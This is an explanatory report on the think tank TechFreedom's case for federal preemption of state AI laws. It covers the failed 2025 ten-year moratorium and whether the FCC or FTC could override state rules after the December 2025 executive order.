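# TechFreedom and federal preemption of state AI laws, including the 2025 moratorium

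## Who TechFreedom is and why it wants one national AI rule

TechFreedom is a small technology policy think tank in Washington, D.C., that wants Congress, not the states, to set the rules for artificial intelligence. Under the Constitution, federal law can displace state law, which is called preemption. Since 2025, members of Congress and the Trump administration have tried several times to use preemption to block state AI laws. The best-known attempt, the moratorium, would have stopped states from enforcing AI-specific laws for ten years, but the Senate struck it from a budget bill in July 2025 by a vote of 99 to 1. TechFreedom's position predates the moratorium and grew out of an argument about privacy law.

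### The organization

Berin Szóka, a telecommunications and internet lawyer, founded TechFreedom in 2010, according to his Lawfare contributor profile, *Berin Szóka*. He told InsideSources that he started it because his previous employer, the Progress and Freedom Foundation, had closed in the financial downturn, and he wanted to continue its work and add civil liberties and surveillance. Other accounts give the year as 2011, probably because the group's launch article, the Washington Examiner's *TechFreedom* (2011), came out that January. Szóka is still president and now works from Europe, according to Tech Policy Press' *Berin Szóka*.

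Two other lawyers do much of the writing on AI. Andy Jung, associate counsel, made the group's fullest case for a national rule in *Comments of TechFreedom*, Jung (2025). He describes the group's aim as "promoting technological progress that improves the human condition" and its approach to AI regulation as light-touch and federally led. James Dunstan, senior counsel, deals with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates communications networks. In a later TechFreedom release, he called preemption of "counterproductive" state AI laws necessary but said it "must come from Congress, not the FCC".

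TechFreedom has a small budget. ProPublica's *Techfreedom*, a compilation of tax filings, shows that it took in $1.46 million in 2024, all from contributions, and spent $1.70 million. The deficit was its third in a row and left net assets of about $103,000. The compilation does not name the donors. Gizmodo reported in 2021 that Google listed TechFreedom among the organizations that receive the most substantial contributions from its public policy team. InfluenceWatch's *TechFreedom*, a secondary source, also lists the Charles Koch Institute and the National Association of Broadcasters as donors in 2019. Google has an obvious stake in how states regulate AI, so TechFreedom's argument should be checked closely, but the funding does not make the argument wrong.

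### How federal law displaces state law

Preemption rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which puts federal law above state law, and it takes three forms.

In express preemption, Congress states in a statute that federal law overrides state law. For example, the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 bars states from enforcing laws related to an airline's prices, routes or services.

Conflict preemption arises when a company cannot obey both federal and state law, or when the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), federal rules required generic drug makers to copy the brand-name label, while state law required a stronger warning. The Supreme Court held that the federal rules prevailed.

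Field preemption applies when federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves the states no room to regulate, even if state and federal law don't conflict. The usual example is nuclear safety, where a state may not set its own radiation-safety standards for reactors, even ones that a plant could meet alongside the federal standards.

In all three kinds of preemption, a federal law overrides a state law, so if Colorado's AI rules clash with California's, neither state's law gives way. Congress has passed no general AI statute for state laws to conflict with, so TechFreedom is asking for express preemption. Jung points out that this is not unusual, since federal statutes already preempt state law in banking, securities, medical devices, car safety and tobacco.

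### What the states require

Four state laws matter most as of December 2026. Colorado's deals with automated decisions. In May 2026 the state replaced its 2024 AI Act, which had never taken effect, with a narrower statute. The new law applies from January 1, 2027 unless a suit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), lists duties covering software that materially influences decisions about a person's education, job, housing, credit, insurance, health care or public benefits. Developers must document the software's intended uses and known limitations. Businesses that use it must notify people, explain an adverse decision within 30 days, correct wrong data and offer human review on request. Only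 the attorney general enforces these duties, because the law gives individuals no new right to sue.

The other three laws cover developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models. All three are built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires published safety frameworks and protects whistleblowers. It also gives developers 15 days to report an incident, according to The Paypers' "New York RAISE Act" (November 2026). New York's RAISE Act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that they must register by January 1, 2027, publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. It puts fines at up to $1 million for a first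 violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026 and which starts in 2027, adds yearly audits, according to PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026).

### From privacy to AI

In 2018 California passed a consumer privacy law that would take effect in 2020. Industry feared a "patchwork", preemption supporters' word for differing state laws that a company selling nationwide must all obey. Axios' *Industry moves to shape Trump administration privacy plans* (2018) reported that industry hoped federal rules would preempt the state ones in time. TechFreedom took the same side in comments to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, arguing that any federal privacy law should explicitly preempt state consumer privacy rules.

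In TechFreedom's announcement of those comments, Szóka called California's law sloppy and said that inconsistent state laws made a unified federal framework urgent. But he saw "little reason to think Congress is capable of forging a compromise" that would leave innovation unharmed, and he proposed an expert commission to do the preparatory work. Congress still had not passed a comprehensive privacy law when a House working group took up the subject again in February 2025.

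In March 2025, when the federal government was collecting ideas for its AI Action Plan, TechFreedom recommended that the plan begin by dispelling the "myth" that AI is unregulated. TechFreedom argued that existing laws, such as those on fraud and discrimination, already apply to AI, so the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (which enforces consumer protection and competition law) and other agencies should enforce those laws instead of writing new rules. TechFreedom's announcement of the filing doesn't call for preemption, although Jung later cited the filing in support of a national approach.

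The March argument alone doesn't justify preemption. If existing law is enough, new AI rules are unnecessary whether states or Congress write them. To show that Congress should forbid state AI rules, TechFreedom also needed to show that those rules do harm beyond being redundant. Jung addressed this in comments to the House privacy working group on April 7, 2025, the month before the moratorium surfaced in Congress.

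### The argument of April 2025

The working group had asked how a federal privacy law should treat state AI rules. Jung answered that it should preempt them, for these reasons:

1. Companies offer AI services nationwide, so one state's regulation "will inevitably demand compliance by all American companies".
2. States lack the institutional capacity to regulate a technology that changes this fast. Federal regulators would bring a national perspective and technical expertise.
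3. The states disagree about how risky AI is, and their laws pile conflicting obligations on the same company.
4. A single set of rules would make it cheaper for small businesses to enter the market, and lower costs would mean lower prices.
5. Europe and China have each harmonized their rules internally, so their companies have one model to follow and American companies do not.

His main example is California, where by his count eighteen new AI laws took effect in January 2025. One treats AI-generated data as personal information under the state's privacy law. Another makes non-consensual deepfake pornography a crime and lets victims sue. The attorney general and several agencies share enforcement, and the state's privacy agency was then proposing further rules on automated decisions.

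Eighteen laws from California alone cannot show that state laws conflict with one another. The count is also a poor measure of compliance work, since a ban on deepfake pornography adds little for a company that sells accounting software. Jung goes from "hundreds of potential bills" under consideration to companies being subject to "hundreds of state laws" without saying how many laws are in force.

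OpenAI, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the International Center for Law and Economics and the R Street Institute also asked for preemption in their comments on the AI Action Plan. OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz have money at stake, and the four requests differed somewhat. OpenAI complained of uncertainty from "some state-based liability regimes", while the International Center for Law and Economics wanted to preempt only conflicting state rules, not all of them.

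### Duplication and conflict

The most direct reply to the patchwork argument came in June 2025 from Kristin O'Donoghue, a junior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. *A Patchwork of State AI Regulation Is Bad. A Moratorium Is Worse* (O'Donoghue, 2025) accepts that differing laws cost companies money. Colorado and Utah, for instance, had different disclosure requirements, so a company needed a separate process for each. But companies were still operating across state lines despite paying more to do so, and O'Donoghue knew of no clear case in which a company could not obey two states' AI laws at once.

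That was before most of the laws described above had passed, so it should be checked against newer ones. California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's statute, and *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, compares the two. A large property company might score rental applicants in both states and have a trained employee make the final choice. California's rules don't apply if that employee understands the score, weighs it with the other relevant information and has authority to decide differently, but Colorado's statute still applies if the score has more than a trivial effect on the outcome. If no employee is involved, both apply. California requires a detailed notice before the company uses the software, along with an opt-out or an appeal to a human, while Colorado requires a shorter notice beforehand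 and a fuller explanation after a refusal.

Working this out is tedious and means paying a lawyer, but the company can comply with all of it by showing everyone the longer notice, sending the explanation to rejected applicants in Colorado, and having one team handle appeals from both states. The frontier laws' deadlines also seem compatible, since a developer that reports an incident to both states within New York's 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline.

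Two state laws truly conflict when a company cannot obey both, however much it spends. For example, Colorado makes companies keep compliance records for at least three years, so a law in another state ordering them to delete the same records after one year would create a conflict. Business groups have not shown such a conflict between two states' AI laws. Crenshaw's (2026) *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, objected in October that parts of Colorado's draft rules were infeasible in practice and diverged "unnecessarily" from other state and federal frameworks. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that industry groups also raised a conflict with existing laws, but called it only "potential". Conflict could still arise. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act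 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposal for state-licensed audits and limits on computing power that would widen the gap between New York and other states.

So Jung's evidence supports a claim of duplication but not of contradiction. He also complains that one state's rule binds everybody, which O'Donoghue's reply doesn't address. A developer can't easily train one model for California and another for Texas, so it will probably follow the strictest state's rule everywhere. In that case there is little patchwork, but California's legislature is making national policy for people who never voted for it. A company that screens tenants can run a different process in each state, so it bears the costs of the patchwork, but Colorado's rule affects only its business in Colorado. Both complaints are reasonable, but they mostly apply to different products, and Jung treats them as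 one.

The point about small firms is stronger, and critics of the moratorium concede it. Haykel (2025), in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a white paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, grants that preemption would in principle spare startups high compliance costs. The burden depends on the law, though. New York's RAISE Act has a $500 million threshold that excludes startups, and California's automated-decision rules exempt businesses below certain size and data thresholds. Colorado's statute has no size threshold and covers even nonprofits. Neither Jung nor O'Donoghue estimates the compliance costs in dollars.

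On expertise, Jung relies on a 2010 law review article that contrasts federal regulators with municipal officials, elected judges and lay juries. That isn't a good description of California's specialist privacy agency. Colorado is a better test, though its experience can support either side. The legislature passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it two years later, before it took effect, by 34 votes to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. That could suggest the state lacked the expertise to regulate AI. O'Donoghue would more likely see it as the kind of experiment that states are for, with the mistake confined to one state and corrected quickly.

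The comparison with rivals abroad is the weakest part of the case. The European Union's AI Act shows that one law can cover 27 countries, but it regulates far more uses of AI than any of the four American laws above, so it is not evidence for light regulation.

The moratorium offered no federal standards to replace the state rules it would have blocked, and Haykel and O'Donoghue both criticize it for this. The objection applies less to Jung's April proposal, because he wanted preemption to be part of a comprehensive privacy statute. But a privacy statute offers no substitute for safety frameworks or incident reports, and he wavers in his comments on whether it should displace only state *privacy* rules for AI or state AI frameworks in general. TechFreedom could answer, as it did in March, that existing law already covers most harms. That is plausible for fraud, but less so for a dangerous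 failure that hasn't hurt anyone yet, which no fraud statute requires a developer to report. Congress has since passed little that could replace the state laws on either subject, much as Szóka feared in 2018.

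## The 2025 moratorium: what it said, who backed it and why it failed

A month after Jung sent his comments to the privacy working group, House Republicans put a much blunter form of preemption into that year's budget bill. The House Energy and Commerce Committee released the text on May 11, 2025, according to Tech Policy Press (2025). The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214.

### What the House passed

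The moratorium was one sentence in section 43201, followed by several pages of exceptions and definitions. The text that the US House of Representatives (2025) passed would have barred states, cities and counties from enforcing their own laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years from enactment. Cantwell (2025) pointed out in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* that states could still have passed such laws but would have had little reason to. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, was a leading opponent of the moratorium.

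The committee's first draft covered only laws "regulating" AI. IAPP reported that shortly before passage, the House added the other two verbs, limited the ban to systems "entered into interstate commerce" and exempted criminal penalties. The commerce limit would have changed little for companies, since almost all commercial software crosses state lines.

The definitions covered much more than chatbots. An "automated decision system" was any process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that produces a score, classification or recommendation to replace or materially influence a human decision. A tenant score calculated with ordinary statistics would have counted as one.

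The exceptions had these parts:

- A state could enforce a law whose primary purpose and effect was to help people deploy AI, for instance by removing legal obstacles or speeding up permits.
- The law could not put substantive requirements on AI, such as design rules, documentation or civil liability. A requirement was allowed if federal law imposed it, or if a generally applicable law (one that covers AI only because it covers everything) imposed it equally on non-AI systems that do a comparable job.
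- Any fee or bond had to be reasonable, based on cost and the same for comparable non-AI systems.
- Separately, a state could enforce any provision to the extent that breaking it carried a criminal penalty.

The House joined the first three parts with "and". Read literally, the text required a law to promote AI, treat it equally and charge fair fees, and a ban on fraud would fail that test because its purpose is not to promote AI. Frazier and Thierer (2025) treated the parts as alternatives in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, a guide for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Their reading is probably the better one, since the passage on generally applicable laws would otherwise have almost no effect. They also noted that courts may presume that Congress does not mean to displace the states' traditional powers unless it says so clearly. Still, the drafting would have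 left judges to decide whether a state could apply its ordinary consumer law to AI.

Since May 2024, Utah has required certain businesses to disclose that a consumer is dealing with generative AI. Under the House text, Utah could not have enforced that rule against, for example, a recruitment firm that uses a chatbot to answer applicants' questions, because the rule singles out AI.

On Frazier and Thierer's reading, a state ban on deceptive practices would have applied if the chatbot lied to applicants about pay, just as it would if a human recruiter did. On the literal reading, the ban would have applied only if a court decided that a law against deception doesn't "regulate" AI. Prosecutors could have charged criminal fraud on either reading.

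The ranking algorithm would have fallen under Colorado's original AI Act, then due to start in February 2026, which required reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The moratorium would have blocked that duty, so the state could not have required the firm to guard against biased software in advance. On the supporters' reading, a general state ban on job discrimination would still have covered the firm, so a rejected applicant could have sued over actual discrimination.

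Frazier and Thierer advised states to avoid this problem by writing technology-neutral laws. A state worried about biased lending, they suggested, could strengthen its discrimination law for "all automated decision-making systems used in lending". That advice doesn't fit the moratorium's text, which protected automated decision systems as well as AI and allowed a requirement only if the same rule applied to comparable systems that were neither. To be safe, the lending law would have had to cover manual scoring too.

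By Cantwell's account, the criminal exception would have let states prosecute people who spread sexually explicit deepfakes, but victims would have lost the right to sue under AI-specific laws. Cantwell also listed 17 states whose privacy laws let people opt out of profiling, and expected those provisions to be unenforceable against AI systems, though the rest of each law would stand. The advocacy group Public Citizen counted more than 200 state laws that the provision would probably preempt, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. If the House text had become law with the rest of the bill in July 2025, it would have run until July 2035. California, New York and Illinois have since required safety frameworks and incident reports, and those requirements would probably have been unenforceable for most of that time.

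### Why the Senate tied it to broadband money

The budget bill offered a way around the filibuster. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, while a budget reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority, and Republicans held 53 seats. But the Byrd rule lets senators strike provisions from a reconciliation bill if they have no effect on the budget, or if their effect is "merely incidental" to some other goal.

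The House had attached the moratorium to $500 million for modernizing the Commerce Department's computer systems. DLA Piper's *Ten-year moratorium on AI regulation proposed in US Congress* (2025) quotes Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, calling the moratorium "a necessary term and condition" of that spending. But the department could seemingly buy software whether or not states such as Colorado regulated hiring algorithms. Even Americans for Tax Reform, which supported the measure, thought the House version was unlikely to survive the Byrd rule.

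Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote it. Axios (2025) reported that his June 5 draft added $500 million to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program (BEAD), which gives states federal grants for broadband, and barred states that regulated AI from collecting it. Tying federal money to states' AI laws gave the provision a much larger budget effect. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, accepted that approach. By June 25 Cruz had revised the text again and relabeled the moratorium "voluntary" and a "temporary pause", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding* (2025).

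The more money a state could lose, the less voluntary the moratorium was. Congress had already committed $42.45 billion to BEAD, about 85 times the new sum. Bullock and Arnold (2025) concluded in their legal commentary, *The AI Moratorium*, that this older money was at risk, although Cruz maintained that it was safe. The draft tied only new grants to the moratorium, but it also amended BEAD's rules for taking grants back in a way that covered all "grant funds", whatever their date. A state that accepted any of the new money and later broke the moratorium, even by accident, could therefore lose its whole BEAD award.

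Bullock and Arnold also thought companies could probably sue to enforce the moratorium, because courts had let private parties sue under similar wording in the Airline Deregulation Act. If so, a friendly Commerce Department could not have protected a state that took the money.

### Supporters and opponents

Supporters mostly argued against a patchwork of state laws. Obernolte said that entrepreneurs would struggle with 50 different sets of rules, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick added a national security argument. Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, warned that startups would be crushed. Its statement appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. The most useful ally was Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, whose state had passed the broadest AI law. In testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*,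 Thierer quoted Polis's view that a patchwork of state rules can hold back innovation and "deter competition in an open market".

The moratorium drew opposition from both parties. Its opponents included legislators from all 50 states, 40 attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. More than 260 state lawmakers signed a joint letter against it, according to MeriTalk. The attorneys general warned that it would nullify protections that states had passed or proposed. State officials also objected to losing their authority while Congress offered no AI law of its own.

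DLA Piper said it was uncommon for Congress to preempt state laws without any federal legislation on the subject. Frazier and Thierer replied with two precedents from the 1990s. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 stopped states from keeping companies out of the telephone business, and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 stopped "multiple and discriminatory" taxes on online commerce. They argued that Congress did not replace the state rules with new federal ones in either case.

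The telecommunications example is weak, because the FCC already regulated that industry and continued to. The internet tax law is a closer parallel, but it removed one kind of tax and left states free to regulate online business in other ways. It also started as a temporary measure that Congress made permanent in 2016, which makes it an awkward precedent for supporters who presented the AI moratorium as a pause.

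Supporters argued that a pause would give Congress time to write a national law. Andrews reported in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that TechNet, a technology trade association, made this argument, and Obernolte hoped that the full ten years would not be necessary. But nothing in the House text required Congress to act or ended the moratorium early if it didn't. Companies that were content with no state rules would also have had less reason to negotiate federal ones. An advocate at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told StateScoop that he might accept a moratorium paired with a federal framework, but that removing state rules based only on a promise was "completely unreasonable".

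### The compromise and the vote

Cruz's most prominent Republican opponent was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state's ELVIS Act protects performers from AI imitations of their voices. On June 29 the two senators agreed on a version that cut the moratorium to five years. It exempted state laws on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness, but only if they put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

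In *The AI Moratorium*, a follow-up published that evening, Arnold and Bullock (2025) argued that this condition undid the exemption. A law against AI voice clones falls almost entirely on AI companies, so a court could easily find its burden disproportionate. The condition might also have endangered general laws, such as those on data protection, that the earlier text had exempted. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* argued that the compromise merely named some general laws that would be exempt. That reading doesn't explain why the senators added a burden test to laws they meant to protect.

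Blackburn abandoned the deal in less than a day. In a statement to Axios (2025), she said the states had to stay free to act until Congress passed "federally preemptive legislation", naming a children's safety bill and an online privacy framework. So she was open to preemption but wanted the federal protections first.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 at 4:24 a.m. on July 1 to adopt Blackburn's amendment removing the moratorium, according to the Senate Press Gallery's log (2025). Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against removal. Cruz himself voted to remove it. He told the Senate that President Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement". Cruz partly blamed "outside interests" for its collapse.

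The margin greatly overstates the opposition. If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted for removal, they needed four Republicans to reach 51, and Andrews counted four who had vocally opposed the provision from the start, including Blackburn. With Blackburn on Cruz's side, there might have been only 50 votes for removal, and an amendment fails on a tie. Once she switched, Cruz and his allies had little to gain from a recorded defeat on a measure that their own governors disliked.

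The budget rules contributed a good deal to this outcome. The moratorium had to be tied to federal spending to avoid needing 60 Senate votes, which it had no prospect of getting. That link let opponents tell every state that its broadband grants were at risk, a tactic that Axios (2025) credited with helping to defeat the moratorium. It would also have faced difficulty in the House, which had first passed the bill by a single vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, was among the members who refused to back a final bill containing the moratorium.

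### What TechFreedom said about it

TechFreedom's documented comments on the moratorium began after the vote. In a July announcement, TechFreedom (2025) listed its related work, with nothing between a webinar on April 16 and two podcasts on July 10. Jung's April filing shows that the group already wanted preemption, but not that it campaigned for this bill.

Corbin Barthold, TechFreedom's internet policy counsel, discussed the measure in one of those podcasts, *Tech check*, from the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group. He called it poorly crafted and its ten-year term "kind of insane" for a technology changing this fast. He would have accepted a shorter term and wanted a more careful definition of what the ban covered. But he thought keeping states away from AI training and outputs was "definitely directionally correct".

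Jung had written about compliance costs, while Barthold worried about states controlling what AI systems tell people. He expected Democratic states to make developers liable for disparate impact, meaning unequal results between demographic groups even when nobody intended to discriminate. He argued that such measures would put "a thumb heavily on the scale of outputs". He expected Republican states to respond with "equally stupid" mandates of their own.

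This is a serious objection to laws that dictate a chatbot's answers. It is weaker against hiring rules, because federal employment law has long allowed disparate-impact claims, and it hardly applies to a duty to report safety incidents. The moratorium covered all three kinds of law, which fits Barthold's own complaint about its drafting.

On July 24 TechFreedom and the Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group, held a webinar with Matt Perault, head of AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz. The announcement said that the Senate had killed efforts to block state regulation "for now". The webinar covered why the moratorium failed and whether governments should regulate outcomes instead of models. It became an episode of TechFreedom's podcast, titled *The State of AI Regulation*.

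In a September 2025 release about comments to the Justice Department and the National Economic Council, Szóka acknowledged the objection that the moratorium would have displaced state consumer protection law. He said TechFreedom agreed that such law should apply to AI as it does to any other technology, but wanted "a unified approach". Under this approach, Congress would stop states from applying their own consumer protection laws to AI and let their attorneys general enforce federal law instead.

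Szóka described the moratorium as covering "any state law or regulation", which is broader than its text. His own proposal went further than the moratorium in one respect, because it would have stopped states from using their general consumer laws against AI companies. Frazier and Thierer had defended the House bill by pointing out that it left states that power. Under Szóka's plan, if the recruitment firm's chatbot gave false information about pay, the state attorney general would have to sue under federal law in federal court. Unlike the moratorium, though, his plan offered a replacement for what it removed.

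By October the administration was looking at whether federal agencies could preempt state AI laws, which Congress had declined to do. Dunstan, Szóka and Jung (2025) told the White House science office that the FCC had no authority to do so. Jung (2026) was still looking to Congress the following summer, and argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that preemption would require a bipartisan deal even with all three branches of the federal government involved. Cruz and his House allies had used the budget process in 2025 to avoid needing such a deal.

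## Whether the president, agencies or courts can override state AI laws

On December 11, 2025, five months after the Senate vote, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, known here as the December 2025 order. Its stated aim was a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI in place of 50 state ones. An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot cancel a state law by itself, so Trump gave the agencies five indirect tools. Jung reviewed their progress on June 22, 2026:

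- **Lawsuits.** The Justice Department was to set up a task force to sue states whose AI laws it considered unconstitutional, already preempted or otherwise unlawful. It did so on January 9, the only agency to meet its deadline, and joined a suit against Colorado in April.
- **A list of "onerous" state laws.** The Commerce Department had not published one, three months after the March 11 deadline.
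- **Broadband money.** Commerce was also to issue a notice making states with onerous laws ineligible for BEAD grants. It had not done that either.
- **An FCC disclosure standard.** The FCC was to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. It had 90 days from the publication of the Commerce list to start, so without a list it had no deadline.
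- **An FTC policy statement.** The FTC was to explain when its ban on deception preempts state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. It missed the March deadline and released a draft in July.

By December 2026, the documented results were one intervention in a lawsuit and one draft statement. Two of the tools would not have overridden any state law even if Commerce had acted on time, because a state's law stays in force when the state loses a grant.

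ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning. On December 1, CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications companies, said state AI regulation was still expanding, with interest from both parties.

### Why TechFreedom thinks the FCC lacks the power

The idea of using the FCC predated the order. In July 2025 the administration asked the commission, in its AI Action Plan, to evaluate whether state AI rules interfered with the commission's work. The FCC's chair, Brendan Carr, suggested that the Communications Act might let the commission override some of those rules. Dunstan, Szóka and Jung argued in their October filing with the White House science office that courts would reject such an attempt.

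In a 1986 case about the FCC, the Supreme Court held that an agency can preempt state law only when it acts within the power Congress gave it. The Communications Act of 1934 gives the FCC power over "communication by wire and radio". The act's national security provisions are also narrow, covering matters such as devices that interfere with radio reception and carriers' cooperation with the police.

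Federal law defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. The definition doesn't require a communications network. An AI system may send its results over one, but TechFreedom argued that this gives the FCC no more power over AI than the trucking of produce on highways gives the Transportation Department over farming.

The definition is weaker evidence than TechFreedom suggests, because most people reach chatbots over the internet. The filing's comparison with Netflix is stronger. Netflix cannot work without a network and uses an enormous amount of capacity, yet the FCC has never regulated it. Even when the commission imposed net neutrality rules on broadband companies in 2010, it exempted businesses that provide content and applications over those companies' networks.

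The FCC sometimes claims "ancillary" authority to regulate something its statute doesn't mention, on the grounds that doing so helps it carry out a duty the statute does mention. TechFreedom cited two rulings by the federal appeals court in Washington that limit this authority. In 2005 the court struck down the "broadcast flag", a rule meant to stop people from copying digital television programs, because it had no basis in any specific statute and was "ancillary to nothing". In the 2010 *Comcast* case, the FCC argued that a general policy declared by Congress was enough, and the court replied that this would free the commission from its "congressional tether". A national AI policy announced by the president is an even weaker basis for FCC authority than a policy declared by Congress.

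Carr suggested using Section 253 of the Communications Act, which bars state rules that "prohibit or have the effect of prohibiting" anyone from providing a telecommunications service. TechFreedom answered that courts require a serious obstacle, not just a higher cost, and have let states keep policing matters such as deceptive billing. It also argued that AI is not telecommunications, which the act defines as transmitting information of the user's choosing "without change in the form or content". A chatbot does not fit that definition, since it is meant to return something different from what the user typed.

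The best argument for FCC preemption, however, doesn't depend on AI being a telecommunications service. Phone companies could use AI to route calls or manage congestion, and a state AI law that made this impossible might have the effect of prohibiting their service. TechFreedom's conclusion leaves room for a similar argument, because it accepts that the FCC may protect networks from AI that could disrupt them. But this would reach only a small part of state AI law, since Colorado's rules on hiring software and California's on frontier models don't prevent companies from running phone networks.

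The disclosure standard in the December 2025 order has the same weakness. An FCC standard could displace California's reporting rules only if the FCC had the power to make AI developers report to it.

Groups that disagree with TechFreedom about preemption agree with it that the FCC lacks the power to override state AI laws. Twenty-three state attorneys general, who oppose preemption altogether, take this position. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group for an open internet, reached the same conclusion from a 2025 appeals court ruling that the FCC could not classify broadband as a telecommunications service. TechFreedom considered that ruling irrelevant, because AI would not be a telecommunications service however the FCC classified broadband.

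### Why the FTC would need more than a policy statement

The FTC has a better claim to regulate AI companies. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in almost every industry, and the agency has already used it against companies that made false claims about AI products. In October 2025, TechFreedom asked the FTC for a policy statement explaining which AI practices are unfair or deceptive, but it did not ask for one that preempts state law.

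Jung (2026), in *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited*, argued that such a statement would not work. Section 5 has no express preemption clause, and it doesn't occupy the field, since all states have their own consumer protection laws and the FTC often works with the states to enforce them. That leaves conflict preemption, which would apply if a state law forced companies to deceive consumers, but Jung knew of no such law in effect.

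He also thought that courts, which presume against preemption, would hesitate to find that a state law conflicts with a statute as general as Section 5. Jung argued that the FTC would need to write a specific rule to preempt state laws. Its special procedures for consumer protection rules require two rounds of notice and comment, economic analyses, evidence that the deceptive practice is widespread, and probably hearings. Jung expected this to take years. IAPP's *Can the FTC preempt state AI laws?* said the process usually takes about seven years, longer than the rest of Trump's term, and agreed that a policy statement could not create new preemptive effect.

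On March 10, the day before the FTC's deadline, TechFreedom sent the agency an open letter, *Deceptive AI Policy Statement* (2026), asking it to take public comment before issuing its policy statement. TechFreedom wrote that Section 5 "by its terms, preempts no state law" and that whether some state laws might still conflict with it was a complex question. Earlier policy statements had summarized settled law, but TechFreedom saw little to summarize on AI. The FTC's website listed only 13 consumer protection cases involving AI, and none seemed to have produced a decision on the merits.

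The letter gave three reasons for taking comments. First, courts give more weight to an agency's reading of a statute if the agency has considered it thoroughly. In 2010 an appeals court deferred to the FTC partly because the agency had taken comments when it didn't have to, and in 2012 the Supreme Court refused to defer to the Labor Department partly because the department hadn't taken comments. Second, the FTC had only two of its five commissioners, both Republicans, so nobody was likely to write a dissent pointing out weak reasoning. Third, a 1999 executive order requires agencies to consult the states before they preempt state law.

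TechFreedom worried that states might comply with the statement even if it had no legal force. It quoted FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, who had objected in 2024 to agencies announcing "de facto rules" through supposedly nonbinding statements.

### What the FTC proposed

Both FTC commissioners voted to publish a proposed policy statement, and the agency asked for public comments by July 31 (FTC, 2026). In the draft, the FTC argues that AI companies lead consumers to expect accurate and objective answers, so a company that secretly steers its system toward an ideological goal may be deceiving them. Ordinary mistakes, or "hallucinations", don't count as deception, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026).

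The FTC says that complying with a state's requirements does not excuse deception, and that Section 5 impliedly preempts a state law to the extent that the two conflict. It cites Colorado's AI Act as an example, saying the law may pressure companies to make their systems less accurate.

Suppose a developer sells software that ranks job applicants and advertises the rankings as accurate. To avoid liability under Colorado's original act, it adjusts one group's scores without telling anyone. On the FTC's theory, the developer has deceived its customers, and Colorado's law doesn't excuse it. But under the FTC's draft, which Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reproduces, the developer may be able to avoid deception by being truthful about what its model aims to do. If it discloses the adjustment, it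 can obey both Colorado and the FTC, so there is no conflict for federal law to resolve.

Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had already repealed the act when the FTC made it the center of its case. The replacement law's main duties, such as notices and human review, do not require companies to make truthful outputs less accurate.

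Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* concluded that the FTC's draft policy statement makes no meaningful argument for implied preemption but takes a fairly aggressive approach to regulating AI models. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a law firm's analysis, said the preemption theory might give companies a federal argument against state laws, but warned of significant uncertainty until a court tests it.

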